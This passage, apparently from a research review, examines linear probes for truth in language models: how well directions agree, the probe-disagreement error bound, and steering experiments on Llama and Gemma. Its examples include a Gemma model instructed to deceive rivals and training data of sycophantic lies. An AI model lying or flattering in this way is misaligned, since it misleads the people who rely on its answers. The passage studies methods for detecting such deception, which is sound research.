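In the earlier example of two long clouds, the ideal LR and mass-mean directions have a cosine of 0.74, although there is only one truth feature. Suppose limited data leave the estimated LR direction at a cosine of 0.5 with its ideal, and the estimated mass-mean direction at 0.9 with its own. If the errors are independent and spread over many dimensions, the expected cosine between the two estimates is about

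0.74 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.33.

Redundancy can lower it further, as in the earlier example of two accurate probes with a cosine of 0.

Ying and colleagues found that the plain cosine between their probes for definitional and empirical truth was close to zero, even though transfer between the two had an AUROC of 0.99. The cosine was also close to zero between their probes for sycophantic lies and definitional truth, where transfer had an AUROC of 0.60. A near-zero cosine therefore did little to distinguish a pair that shares a usable direction from one that mostly doesn't.

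Disagreement between two probes' verdicts is more informative than a difference in angle between their directions. When two probes give opposite verdicts on a statement, one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 20% of statements, their error rates add up to at least 20%, so at least one probe is wrong on 10% or more. Calculating this bound requires no truth labels. Agreement doesn't put a similar limit on error rates, because two probes with identical verdicts could both be wrong on every statement.

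Disagreements are most useful on statements where the candidate explanations make opposite predictions. Jayabahu's two probes were both perfect on allies but conflicted on rivals, so even someone who didn't know the secret bits could have found the problem by comparing the probes' scores on rivals.

### Predicting truth without improving answers

A direction can predict truth perfectly even if the model doesn't use it. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he doesn't act on them. Following the philosopher Harding, they suggest that an internal pattern represents a property only if the pattern carries information about the property, the model uses the pattern, and the pattern can misrepresent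 the property. Agreement among probes is mainly evidence about the first condition.

Ying and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses truth directions when answering 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured the difference between the two answers' log probabilities. They then added a fixed multiple of each truth direction to the output of the feed-forward network at layer 15.

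The general direction changed this difference by −0.07 on average, the slight worsening mentioned earlier. Directions specific to one domain changed it by +0.05. Both effects were larger, at about −0.11 and +0.10, in the tenth of questions where the model initially preferred the correct answer most strongly. The difference barely changed on questions where the model initially preferred the wrong answer. The specific directions therefore mostly strengthened correct answers that the model already favoured.

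The researchers suggest that the general direction is a sum of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output. This suggestion can't be literally true of the specific directions they tested, because their procedure makes these perpendicular to the general one. It also wouldn't explain the harm, since a small push along a sum of helpful directions should help. The sycophantic lies in the general direction's training data are a more plausible cause.

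The result doesn't rule out that the model uses a general truth feature. All the directions came from LR probes, and steering along the class-mean difference might have another effect. The experiment also covered only one layer and one multiple, and the effects are small enough that a comparison with random directions would help.

Mallen and colleagues found that mass-mean directions affected their models' output much more than LR or whitened mass-mean directions did, which matches the pattern in Marks and Tegmark's NIEs. Mallen and colleagues intervened by reflecting each activation across the plane perpendicular to the probe. If the probe is at an angle θ to the mean difference Δ, this multiplies the gap between true and false statements along Δ by 1 − 2cos²θ. The factor is −1 for the mass-mean direction, which reverses the gap completely, and 0.5 for a probe at 60 degrees, which halves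 the gap but keeps its sign. Part of the mass-mean direction's advantage therefore follows from the geometry of the intervention.

In Jayabahu's game, the direction that detected truth better had less effect on the model's answers. He steered a Gemma model that had instructions to deceive rivals, and counted how often it told them the truth when the secret bit was 1. Depending on the steering strength, this share ranged from 37% to 52% with the direction that predicted truth for both allies and rivals, and from 16% to 93% with the direction trained only on allies. But he steered the model the same way whether the bit was 0 or 1, so the second direction may just make the model more or less likely to answer "1".
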